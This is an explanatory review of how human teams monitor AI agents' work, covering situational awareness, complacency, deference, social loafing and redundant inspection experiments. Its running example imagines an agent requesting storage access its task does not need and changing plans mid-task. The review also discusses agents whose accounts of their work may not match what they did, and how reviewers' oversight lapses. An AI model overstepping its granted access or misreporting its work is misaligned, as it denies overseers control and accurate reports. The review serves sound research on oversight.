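# Shared situational awareness and deference in human teams that review the work of AI agents

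## Review teams for AI agents and the ideas used to study them

A review team is two or more people who share the job of checking what an AI system produces, before or after it takes effect. Increasingly, that system is an AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, for example by changing code or files. Agents make mistakes, some of which are hard or impossible to undo, so organisations have people review their work. Most of the ideas used to study these reviewers predate AI agents and come from social psychology and human factors. Human factors is the study of how people work with machines, and it developed around cockpits, control rooms and military crews.

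Suppose an agent at a software company submits a pull request, a proposed code change that others can examine before anyone merges it. The change speeds up a slow report, but it also requests permission to read a storage folder that the report doesn't seem to need. A junior engineer notices the odd request after a senior engineer has already approved the change. A security specialist knows that the folder has held customer passwords since last week but hasn't opened the pull request yet. The junior engineer says nothing, and the change is merged.

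### What each person knows, and what the team knows

Human factors researchers would describe this as a failure of situational awareness. The best-known account, by Mica Endsley, has three levels. Perception is noticing what is happening, comprehension is understanding what it means, and projection is anticipating what comes next. In *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, Stanton, Salmon and Walker count Endsley's 1995 paper on the model among the most cited in ergonomics.

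The junior engineer has perception but little comprehension or projection. Comprehension would mean understanding that the folder holds passwords. Projection would mean foreseeing that the agent, on its next run, could copy them into a log that half the company can read. Distinguishing the levels helps because failures at each level need different fixes. Highlighting every permission request in red would help a reviewer who overlooked the request, but not the junior engineer, who saw it.

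Endsley extended the model to groups. Team situational awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness their role requires. If company rules make the senior engineer responsible for permissions, the senior engineer has to know about this one, even if the junior engineer already does. Shared situational awareness is narrower. It is the degree to which members have the same awareness where their roles overlap. All three people in the example need to know what the permission opens up, but they don't all need to know why the report was slow. Circulating every such detail would make the important one harder to notice.

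These definitions assume that there is a team. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter by a committee of the US National Academies, follows earlier research in defining a team by common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. People who separately report to a superior and separately receive orders don't qualify. Much code review looks similar, in that two people open the same page on different days, each click a button and never communicate. The term "review team" can therefore describe people who share a job without necessarily doing it together.

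Even people who talk to each other can be less aligned than they think. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) followed two research teams, one of which had built its workflow around agents. In that team, three members gave three different answers to one question from an agent. Members of the other team described believing that everyone was pursuing the same objective while they held slightly different ideas of the priorities or of what would count as success. Because nobody had disagreed with anyone, the differences tended to stay hidden until the next meeting.

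Disagreement is useful once it surfaces. If the junior engineer thinks the folder holds passwords and the senior engineer thinks it holds test data, a short conversation will probably lead one of them to look. It is worse if both wrongly think it holds test data, because nothing inside the team will prompt either of them to check. They will discover the mistake only through something outside the team, such as an alarm or a customer's complaint. Endsley's definition of shared situational awareness requires only that the members' pictures match, so a team can have a high degree of it and still be wrong about the folder.

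### The rival view, in which awareness is spread over people and tools

Another school doubts that teams should aim for shared awareness. *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) treats awareness as a property of the whole system of people and equipment. In its example, a fire-fighter carries a handheld gas analyser that measures the level of toxic gas and compares it with a threshold. The fire-fighter reads the display, concludes that the building is dangerous and pauses in the doorway. The incident commander sees the pause, takes it as a sign of risk to the crew and switches to a defensive response, without needing to see the reading. The analyser, the fire-fighter and the commander each hold different but compatible information.

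On this view, one part of the system can also make up for a gap in another, as when a colleague or an instrument warns a fire-fighter who hasn't noticed the gas. Stanton and colleagues later called these exchanges of information "transactions" in awareness, in which the receiver reinterprets the information for his or her own purposes. Their review applies the idea to the loss of Air France flight 447. The aircraft's systems could no longer determine its airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the crew didn't know why or what to do with the controls. Questioning only the pilots would uncover just the last part of that sequence.

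When Stanton and colleagues credit a gas analyser with awareness, they mean only that the device holds information relevant to the situation. Endsley replied to their criticism and others in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, attributing them to misreadings of her model. She has a point about sharing, because her definition never required everyone to know everything. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to study individual minds or the connections between them.

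A researcher of Endsley's school would question the three engineers about the folder. A researcher of the distributed school would ask whether the fact about the passwords had any route to the decision, and would find that it had none, because the specialist who knew it was not part of the approval. The easiest fix might be a warning label that appears whenever a pull request touches the folder, so that no engineer would have to learn about last week's changes. But a label only covers dangers that somebody foresaw, and a reviewer who understands the system might catch others. Stanton and colleagues conclude that no single theory is best. They recommend individual models for stable tasks with accepted standards of correct performance, and system models where neither condition holds. Reviewing agents seems closer to the second kind of task, although much of the experimental evidence comes from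 the first.

### Measuring awareness

Endsley's method for measuring situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). People work in a simulation, and at an unpredictable moment the experimenter freezes it, blanks the screens and asks questions such as what the agent has changed, what the new permission gives access to, and what will happen if they approve. The experimenter then scores the answers against what was true in the simulation.

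To measure a team's situational awareness, the experimenter asks each member about what they need to know for their role. To measure shared awareness, the experimenter asks everyone whose roles overlap the same questions. The experimenter has to compare their answers with the truth as well as with one another, because three reviewers could agree that a folder holds test data when it doesn't.

SAGAT measures awareness directly, but it requires known correct answers and a situation that can be paused. A pull request that stays open for three days while reviewers come and go has no obvious point at which to pause. SAGAT also covers only what the experimenter thought to ask about, and a question about permissions may make people look at permissions for the rest of the session.

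Self-rating is much easier. During or after the task, members rate how well they understood what was going on. But a person who never saw the permission request can't lower their rating for missing it, so these ratings mostly measure confidence. Confidence is still worth knowing, because reviewers who don't understand what is going on will probably ask for help if they realize it, but will approve if they feel confident.

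Researchers can also infer awareness from behaviour, such as the time between a problem appearing and someone first flagging it. Review software already logs much of this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, lists several such measures, including how long reviewers spend on an item, how often they escalate or override, and what share of deliberately planted errors they detect. Planted errors are useful because researchers know what reviewers should find, which they don't know in ordinary work.

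However, behaviour is an unreliable guide to what somebody knew. A reviewer who rejects every permission request on principle will flag the dangerous one within seconds without understanding anything about it. Stanton and colleagues accept that people can perform well with poor awareness and badly with good awareness. The reasoning can also become circular, because if a late flag is the proof of poor awareness, poor awareness can't also explain the late flag. The most serious gap for review teams is that the log looks the same whether a junior engineer saw the request and kept quiet or never saw it. Only asking the engineer would reveal the difference, which is a good reason to combine a freeze or an interview with the behavioural record.

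Researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure situational awareness. In 2000 CNA, an American defence research organisation, reported that there was no generally accepted objective way to measure it in individuals or groups, and suggested using estimates tailored to each situation instead. Much later, Stanton and colleagues still found no universally accepted definition of the term.

### Why a reviewer lets something through

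Awareness describes what people know. Another set of terms describes why they didn't look, or looked and did nothing.

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually because the system is mostly right. Skipping some checks on a very reliable system can be sensible, so calling a reviewer complacent requires some idea of how often the system fails and how much harm a failure does. Reviewers tend not to know this, and complacency makes it harder for them to learn. Suppose an agent gets one change in a hundred wrong, and a reviewer properly reads one change in ten, picked at random. Only one change in a thousand will be both wrong and properly read, so even after months of reviewing, the agent will seem close to flawless.

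Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents make this problem especially acute. An agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and it repeatedly stops to request approval. This causes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, several of which concern chatbots or conventional automation, and is mostly about a single user overseeing an agent.

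Complacency can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. Suppose the agent writes a summary of its pull request. If the agent leaves the permission out of the summary and the senior engineer overlooks it as a result, that is an omission error. If the agent recommends granting the permission because the report needs it, and the senior engineer agrees even though the code on the screen never opens the folder, that is a commission error. A tool that raises more warnings may reduce omission errors but also give people more wrong advice to follow.

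Deference, by contrast, means adopting or not contesting a person's judgement because of that person's rank or reputation. It can look the same as relying on a machine, and there is some sense in both, since seniors and good software are right more often than not. But a junior engineer who relies on the agent's summary generally believes it, while one who defers to a senior may privately think the senior is wrong and decide that saying so isn't worth the trouble, especially if the senior writes their performance review. Better evidence should help with reliance, but it may do nothing when someone already has the evidence and is keeping quiet.

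The two combine when a senior colleague has endorsed the machine's output. The junior engineer now sees what appear to be two independent opinions, the agent's and the senior's, but their independence depends on how the senior reviewed the change. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent describes 100 changes as safe and 10 of them aren't. A senior who reads the code carefully might stop 8 of the 10 and approve the other 92 changes, of which 2, or about 2 per cent, are unsafe. A senior who reads only the agent's summary adds no evidence of safety and approves all 100, of which 10 per cent are unsafe. The junior engineer sees the same mark of approval in both cases. If they wrongly assume the senior read the code carefully, they underestimate the risk by a factor of more than four. To act on any doubt, they also have to contradict a superior.

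Another possibility is social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone because responsibility is spread over the group. The junior engineer may skim the change because two other people are on the list. Loafing is one reason a second monitor may add less safety than one would hope. It can also occur in groups that include an AI. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), a study of group discussions that included a generative AI, participants reported how far they had passed responsibility to it. Among those with strong preferences, the answers varied with how the interface placed the AI in the conversation and were lowest in the layout called Roundtable. Participants with more flexible preferences showed no significant difference. The study used self-reports and looked at discussions rather than error-checking, so it gives a reason to investigate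 loafing in review teams but little evidence about whether it occurs there.

A quick approval could come from complacency, deference or loafing, and the log doesn't show which. An experimenter can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time: removing the agent's verdict, hiding the senior's approval, or telling reviewers that nobody else will look. The reviewer may also not be at fault, having lacked a fact that a colleague knew but never mentioned.

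### When the agent's plan changes during the work

Most theory about team awareness assumes that members' understanding of a situation converges as they talk, compare what they expected with what happened, and correct one another. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents undermine this assumption because their behaviour is open-ended in several ways. An agent chooses and revises its steps as it goes, so nobody can inspect them all in advance. It produces fluent explanations whose basis in evidence is hard to establish. It can also change between jobs, when the developer updates the model, somebody edits its instructions, or its memory fills up with earlier work.

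They suggest that under these conditions, repeated interaction may fail to align people and the agent, and may even make them diverge. The agent can revise its plan faster than a person can follow. An early step that nobody questioned limits which steps can come later. Each intermediate result looks reasonable next to the one before it, so the work can drift from its original purpose without a visible error for anyone to correct. Corrections can also become outdated, because what a reviewer learned about the agent may not hold after an update.

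The most important idea for review teams is what Lou and colleagues call "oversight decoupling". People can share an accurate picture of the state of the task and still have lost control of it, because they can see what the agent produced but not how its way of deciding has changed. In the example, all three engineers might agree, correctly, that the report now runs faster and the tests pass, but none of them would know that the agent had switched halfway through to a plan that required broader access to storage. More briefing on the task won't fix this, because the team already understands the task. Lou and colleagues propose fixed points at which a human must authorise the agent again, such as before it goes beyond the original scope of its task, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work to another system.

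This paper is theoretical and contains no data. Much of it consists of questions for future research, and it analyses one human working with one agent, leaving teams of several people for later. The problem also seems less new than the paper suggests. The crew of flight 447 had a similar problem without a language model, since they could tell that the autopilot was off but didn't know why. Agents plausibly add a persuasive account of what they did, which may not match what they actually did. The theory can't settle whether several reviewers would notice the mismatch sooner than one, or would reassure one another that all was well.

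The closest observations come from Lindley and colleagues. Members of one team they studied reported that using agents increased output and widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood. This fits the argument quite well, but the studies covered four people in one team and seven in the other, relied heavily on participants' own accounts, and didn't measure whether anyone caught an error.

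### How much direct evidence there is

Hardly any studies have given a group of people the output of an AI agent, planted a fault in it, and varied who was in the group or who spoke first. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of software developers, describes "significant empirical gaps" in research on overseeing AI, with most of the work either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Evidence is also scarce in security work, where *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, found near-universal agreement that analysts must stay in the loop but only one directly relevant piece of evidence on whether their review works. That evidence came from a sample of ten, in which expert reviewers accepted fabricated threat reports as genuine about as often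 as they accepted real ones.

There is even less research on teams. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) notes that different communities define human-AI teaming inconsistently, and cites earlier calls to look beyond one person supervising one machine. The National Academies committee, in *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, found no model that quantifies which characteristics of a human-AI team matter most. So nobody can currently look up how much a second reviewer improves safety, or what is lost when a junior reviewer is paired with a senior one.

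Evidence from cockpits, clinics and security rooms fills part of the gap because people there work with automated aids that are usually right, some of them outrank others, and researchers can often establish the correct answer afterwards. For example, a simulator records whether the engine had failed, and a later biopsy can show whether the shadow on a scan was cancer.

The differences are large enough to matter, though. A cockpit alarm requires a response within seconds and concerns one aircraft. An agent's pull request may contain hundreds of lines, include its own written justification, and wait for days. An agent may also change its plan halfway through a task or request access to records, while a mammography system just marks an image. Findings about how people treat one another, such as a junior's reluctance to contradict a senior, probably apply to agent review better than any particular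 detection rate does, since they depend less on the machine. This is a judgement about plausibility, and it gets weaker the less the original task resembles reading an agent's work.

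## Two-person crews monitoring an automated aid

The simplest review team is two people who watch the same machine at the same time. If one person notices 70 per cent of the machine's mistakes, an equally good colleague should notice 70 per cent of the rest, so together they should notice 91 per cent. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives this example and adds that the two must work independently, which people who know about each other rarely do. Most experiments on the question have students monitor a simulated cockpit or chemical plant, where an automated aid announces events or controls a process.

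### What an aid does to one person

*Automation*, Skitka's final report on research for NASA, describes how 80 students handled a simplified flight task, half of them with an automated aid. Each student used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. The aid announced these events and which button to press. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could be wrong, but said that the map and gauges were always right. The screen therefore showed everything a student needed to catch the aid's mistakes.

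The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid gave a wrong instruction on another six events. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, although the map or gauges contradicted them. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, against 83.68 for those without. By subtraction, they gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about 6 on the 12 that it got wrong. Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on what the 12 events are. An unreported map marker does little harm, but an unnoticed engine fire could destroy the aircraft, and an organisation that looks only at the average would see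 an improvement in both cases.

### Adding a co-pilot

Skitka then tested whether a second person would catch what the first one missed. This experiment used the same kind of task with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the experimenters randomly made one student the pilot and the other the co-pilot. The pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. Both had to monitor the map and gauges, but the co-pilot also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds before returning to normal, so a co-pilot who spotted it had to get the pilot to act within that time.

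The experimenters also varied the training. They told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. They told a third group that they must verify, and also taught them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

Across all conditions, participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six each. Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference to either number. Only training that explained how people make these errors helped. Students who received it still averaged 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 for those told they could verify and 3.31 for those told they must.

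The training did not reduce omission errors, probably because a silent aid gives people no cue to check, whereas a wrong instruction does. At least one published summary of the experiment reports the opposite, that training reduced omission errors. That summary is almost certainly mistaken, because the final report gives the averages for commission errors, and the journal version by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick agrees with it.

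The study found no difference between pairs and individuals, but it might not have detected a small one. Participants missed about 31 per cent of the unannounced events, or 1.85 out of six. If a lone student missed that many and the members of a pair worked independently, the pair would miss about 10 per cent, or 0.6 events. With 48 crews of each kind, the study would probably have detected an improvement that large. The report gives no separate averages for pairs and individuals, so readers can't tell which group missed fewer events.

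The set-up also made it hard for the second person to be useful. The co-pilots were busy with arithmetic, couldn't press the buttons, and had no more experience than the pilots. A senior engineer who reviews an agent's code with a junior colleague can contribute more. But the students had no rank or career to worry about, so a co-pilot had less reason to keep quiet than many junior employees do.

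### Professional crews

*Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, 2001), a companion study, moved from students to professional pilots, who flew in a simulated cockpit. It reports that the crews still made both kinds of error, and that neither the training nor the display prompts had any effect. The result seems to rule out inexperience as the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence about teamwork because, as Skitka notes, every crew had two people. The claim that crews did no better than individuals therefore rests on error rates from earlier studies of pilots working alone.

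The best predictors of the pilots' performance were how well they had flown on a control leg and how important the event was. The effect of importance is mildly reassuring if it means pilots took more care over serious events.

The crews also showed what the researchers call "phantom memory". The simulation included a false engine fire, and pilots in these studies tended to remember warning signs that they had expected to see but that weren't there. Having a second crew member didn't prevent this. People who investigate a failed review by interviewing the reviewers afterwards may therefore hear sincere accounts of evidence that nobody saw.

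### Counting the checks

The cockpit experiments counted errors, so they couldn't show whether a co-pilot had stopped looking or had looked and failed to notice. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, at the Technical University of Berlin, solved this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. They had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant in which an automated controller reported the state of each reaction chamber, such as "temperature high", and the action it would take. To verify a report, participants had to click open two readings, and the computer logged every click. They had five seconds, plus three more for each reading they opened. Meanwhile, they had to order chemicals and change the coolant in two tanks.

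Some participants monitored the controller alone. Others met a partner and then worked on opposite sides of a partition, where they were not allowed to talk. They were told that both of them were responsible for monitoring the controller and that only the team's result would count. Of 144 reports over about 48 minutes, people working alone fully checked 112.28 on average, while members of pairs checked 84.56, a quarter fewer. If a report counts as checked when either partner checked it, pairs checked 125.00, not significantly more than one person alone. By this measure, pairs were clearly ahead for about the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone gradually checked slightly more and members of pairs slightly less, and most of the lead disappeared.

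Cymek and colleagues conclude that social loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person, which is a little stronger than their numbers support. People working alone checked 78 per cent of the 144 reports, so two people working independently at that rate would together have checked about 137. The pairs checked 125, so on these averages loafing removed roughly half of the possible gain. The experiment had too few participants to tell whether pairs lost half of the gain or all of it.

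The ban on talking also matters, because a pair that could talk might have split the chambers between them and covered nearly everything. One careful person could verify a report completely, so a second check added nothing. Review teams can usually talk, but often nobody decides who will read what.

The controller in this experiment never failed, so the result shows how much participants checked, not how well they detected failures. Domeinski and colleagues in 2007 and Manzey and colleagues in 2013 had already found the same drop in checking among people who believed they had a partner, who were also more likely to miss failures. But participants working alone in those studies performed so close to the maximum that a pair had little room to do better. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) compared pairs with people working alone in two further experiments. Members of pairs who expected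 to be evaluated only as a team found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and even the pair's combined result was no better than one person's.

### Divided attention, trust or loafing

Divided attention may well explain why the co-pilots who were also given multiplication problems added so little. It doesn't explain the Berlin results, because people with a partner had the same other tasks as people without one. The aid in the first cockpit experiment didn't free up attention for anything useful either, since students who had it steered no better than students who didn't.

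Trust in the aid explains less than one might expect about why the students followed its wrong instructions. They believed that it correctly announced about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Although they thought that nearly one instruction in five was wrong, most still followed the wrong ones more often than not. A label warning that the aid could be wrong would have added nothing to what they already believed.

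Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Students who estimated that the aid gave more bad instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, as the negative correlations in the table show. In the discussion, Skitka reverses this result and describes students who thought the aid was more reliable as making fewer errors. The cause of the negative correlations is uncertain, because students who checked more would also have discovered more of the aid's mistakes.

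The best evidence for loafing comes from *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, in which some members of pairs were told to expect feedback on their own performance after the experiment. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and pairs now had an advantage over individuals. The task and the automation were the same, so the promise of feedback shouldn't have restored the missing checks if overload or misplaced trust had caused them.

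Accountability had a less straightforward effect on pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, which had no significant effect. But when the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This can't show that feeling accountable made pilots check more, because careful pilots would probably say they felt accountable and double-check anyway.

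Individual feedback worked on students in Berlin, but imposed accountability failed with pilots. One possible reason is that pilots in a research simulator already assume somebody is watching them, so telling them changes little, whereas a member of a pair can normally check less without anyone noticing. If so, individual accountability should help most where nobody could otherwise tell who did the checking, such as when two reviewers approve a pull request. A team could record which reviewer read which files, or give each reviewer private feedback on planted errors. Either would probably help more than a general reminder that everyone is responsible.

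In all these experiments, people monitored at the same time. Checks made one after another give different results, which depend partly on whether the second person can see what the first found.

### Groups that take advice from AI

A "temperature high" alarm gives a crew little to discuss, but modern AI systems give predictions and explanations that a group can debate before deciding. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, studied this with online workers, who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, the workers saw a short profile and the prediction of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that several US states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone, while 92 groups, intended to have three members each, discussed every case in a chatroom until they agreed.

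The groups went along with the program more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and accuracy did not differ significantly between groups and individuals. The chat logs may explain this, since members used the program's prediction as a starting point for their own opinions and as a tiebreaker when they disagreed. The prediction can therefore settle the very cases in which a member objected to it. When groups did overturn a wrong prediction, however, they were more confident about it than individuals were.

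Chiang and colleagues also compared groups by their members' styles of judgement, which they measured by how far a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge had influenced each person's earlier predictions. More varied groups relied on the program less but were no more accurate. This may be partly because COMPAS was right on only about 57 per cent of the cases in the pool. The profiles also contained too little information to settle a case, so following the program less often wouldn't necessarily help. A code reviewer is in a better position, because a careful reading of the code can often prove the agent wrong.

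Organisations can now add a second AI instead of a second person, and people treat agreement between AIs as evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied human quiz teams that each had two AI advisers. When both advisers gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for correct advice on average. When both agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up their own correct answer more than 10 per cent of the time. When one adviser backed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other adviser's correct advice in 64.5 per cent of cases.

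Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, found something similar among 348 individuals who received advice from one, three or five AIs. People made more accurate decisions with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. The advisers were all small models from one family, each right exactly 70 per cent of the time, so even full agreement was far from proof that the advice was correct. The same caution applies when a team has one agent write a change and a similar agent approve it.

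Seeing the AI's answer seems to be part of the problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model got 76 of 122 low-confidence questions wrong. People who saw its top two answers did much better on the questions it got right, but had no meaningful gain on those it got wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of each question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show this imbalance.

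But showing people the AI's conclusions doesn't always go badly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviewers who checked a list of legal requirements for court rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than either the assistant alone or unassisted reviewers. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some on points that unassisted reviewers got right. They did much better than the students with the cockpit aid, but they also had a specific requirement to check each time and didn't have to hold a joystick steady while checking it.

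## Second inspectors who can or cannot see the first result

In most reviews of software and documents, one person checks the work and a second person checks it later, often after seeing the first person's verdict. The second check may then not be independent of the first, because a reviewer who sees that a senior colleague has approved a change may simply agree.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let m be the chance that a reviewer misses a fault, and d the chance that the second reviewer copies the first one's verdict instead of checking. For a fault to get through, the first reviewer has to miss it, which has probability m. The second reviewer then misses it either by copying, with probability d, or by checking and failing to notice, with probability (1 − d)m. The chance that both miss it is therefore:

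m² + d·m(1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 30 per cent of faults and the second never copies the first reviewer's result, the pair catches 91 per cent. The pair catches 80.5 per cent if the second reviewer copies half the time, and 70 per cent, the same as one reviewer, if the second always copies.

The second reviewer's own score doesn't show how often they copy the first reviewer's verdict. If each catches 70 per cent of faults when working alone, a second reviewer who copies every verdict also catches 70 per cent. A manager who planted errors and compared the two totals would conclude that both people were equally careful. A more useful measure is the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second one catches. That would be 70 per cent without copying, 35 per cent if the second reviewer copies half the time, and zero if they always copy.

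In this formula, d is also the statistical correlation between the two reviewers' misses, so the same loss occurs if they never see each other's verdicts but tend to miss the same things. Two engineers who took the same security course may both overlook a type of flaw that the course didn't cover. If both start from the agent's summary, both may overlook a permission that it doesn't mention. Some faults are also harder for everyone to find. Suppose that every reviewer catches all of the easier half of the faults and 40 per cent of the harder half. Each catches 70 per cent overall, but two reviewers who never communicate together catch only 82 per cent. Blinded review, in which the second reviewer can't see the first one's result, prevents copying but doesn't remove these shared causes of misses.

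### Searching for the letter E

Cymek tested blinded and unblinded review in two experiments with simulated mammograms. Participants looked for the letter E in visual noise and had to ignore the similar letter F. The images were blurry except inside a small rectangle that followed the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each image people searched and for how long. Participants saw four images at a time, in a frame that turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36. They could take as long as they liked but were asked to keep the pink to a minimum. The 36 targets, nine in each of four blocks, appeared in only 32 of the 320 images.

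In the blinded experiment, 20 people worked alone and 40 believed that a partner would inspect the same images before or after them. Neither partner would see the other's marks. The computers weren't connected. Cymek formed the pairs afterwards and counted a target as found if either member had marked it. This is a reasonable substitute for a real blinded pair, because the members of a real pair wouldn't share information either.

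People working alone found an average of 3.58 of the nine targets per block, and pairs found 6.38. Inspectors in pairs showed no sign of social loafing. First inspectors found 4.47 targets and second inspectors 4.10, neither significantly different from people working alone, and all three groups searched for about as long. But pairs raised more false alarms, 3.00 over the whole experiment compared with 1.60 for one person.

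The pairs in Cymek's study detected 70.9 per cent of targets, close to the 72.6 per cent or so expected from two independent inspectors with the members' own detection rates. Cymek compares the pairs with a lower expected rate, based on the people who worked alone. The paper gives this rate as 64.93 per cent, but its own formula gives 63.7. The pairs exceeded both figures, probably because their members happened to find more targets individually than the people working alone.

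People working alone uncovered 89 per cent of the image area but found only 40 per cent of the targets, so most of the targets they missed had probably appeared inside the sharp rectangle without being recognised. For the same reason, a log showing that a reviewer opened every file in a pull request is weak evidence that they checked the files properly.

The second experiment, with 57 people, was unblinded. Second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner, and could remove them or add their own. Cymek scripted the marks to imitate a reliable colleague who becomes tired or distracted. Every target was correctly marked in the first three blocks, and the fourth block had no marks.

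Second inspectors spent 7.02 seconds on each image, compared with 8.89 for first inspectors. They also raised far fewer false alarms, 0.42 over the experiment against 3.84. People working alone spent 7.62 seconds per image, not significantly more than second inspectors, so the difference in time does not show that seeing the marks made second inspectors lazy. About two thirds of that difference comes from first inspectors taking longer than people working alone, perhaps because they knew that a partner would see their marks.

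In the fourth block, when the marks had stopped, second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine targets, people working alone found 3.21, and first inspectors found 4.00, but these differences weren't significant. Pairs found 6.06, so adding a second inspector still clearly helped. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, by contrast, pairs watched a system at the same time and did no better than individuals unless they expected individual feedback.

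However, the second experiment was a weak test of copying. The first inspectors in these pairs found four targets on average, but their partners never saw those marks, so nobody could copy a real partner's verdict. The scripted failure was also easy to notice, because a block with no marks came after three blocks with nine marks each. Second inspectors did search slightly more of the images in the block with no marks. They would not get such a clear sign from a colleague who still marks most problems but misses one in ten.

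### Reliable colleagues and colleagues with a reputation

Cymek and Manzey had found a much larger effect two years earlier, in experiments that Cymek reviews. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while also doing two other tasks. When second inspectors could see the ratings of a nearly faultless partner, they checked much less and missed more defects than people working alone. They didn't put the saved effort into the other task for which they alone were responsible. When second inspectors couldn't see the ratings, their checking didn't drop. Pairs found more defects than individuals in both versions.

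Cymek suggests that the heavier workload may explain why people loafed on the chemical task but not on the simulated mammograms. If so, the chemical task is probably the better guide to code review, because engineers usually fit reviews around their own work. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and nobody has yet run the same task with and without the extra work.

The effect can occur without extra work. In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) had students do a routine check of transcripts for 12 planted errors, either alone or with another supposed checker, who could be a fellow student, a faculty member or a computer. Students spent less time on a transcript and missed more errors when a highly reliable checker had already been through it, but not when the earlier checker was less reliable. They also made fewer errors when others could identify their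 contribution.

A second checker can reasonably spend less time after a good first checker, since there are fewer faults left to find. But the second check exists to catch those faults, and someone who takes less care because the first checker is usually right will also take less care in the rare cases when the first checker has missed something.

People in these experiments could learn from a colleague's work that the colleague was reliable, but at work they often start with a reputation. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) tested whether reputation alone would make a second inspector less careful. Non-destructive testing means looking for flaws in a component without damaging it. Fifty-five trainees, trainers and researchers in the field all checked the same report on ultrasound images of copper canisters for spent nuclear fuel. Some of them heard that the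 first inspector was highly experienced, while others heard nothing about him.

The description made no difference to how many of the first inspector's errors people caught. They could see for themselves that the report was poor. It listed 34 of the 37 signs of a flaw, but it gave the wrong size for eight and included two that didn't exist, so about a third of the task contained mistakes. Afterwards, only five participants rated the first inspector's performance above their own. Cymek's later summary gives the inspector's detection rate as 66 per cent, but it was about 92 per cent. The lower figure seems to be the share of the work that was correct.

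Visible errors can therefore cancel out a good reputation. But in code review, a senior engineer may approve a change without comment, which leaves a junior with nothing to find fault with and only the senior's reputation to go on. Bertović's experiment can't show what happens in that case, or when an inspector with a good reputation also does good work.

Bertović suggests that the participants worked harder than usual to make up for a weak partner. The evidence is that they improved on the report by finding flaws it had left out and removing false alarms. But a checker who accepted the report unread would have scored the same as the report, so any checking could produce an improvement. Without a comparison group that worked under other conditions, we can't tell whether the participants' effort was unusual.

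In a separate experiment, Bertović tested whether first inspectors relax when they know that someone will check after them. The 29 participants did the task twice, once alone and once believing that a partner would repeat it, and performed equally well both times. Cymek's first inspectors didn't relax either. Both studies were small, and the participants knew they were taking part in research, so the results aren't strong evidence about busy engineers at work. Cymek also reviews interview studies of hospitals, in which double-checking medicines came with reduced individual effort, skipped checks under time pressure, and a tendency to defer to authority.

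### A machine as the first inspector

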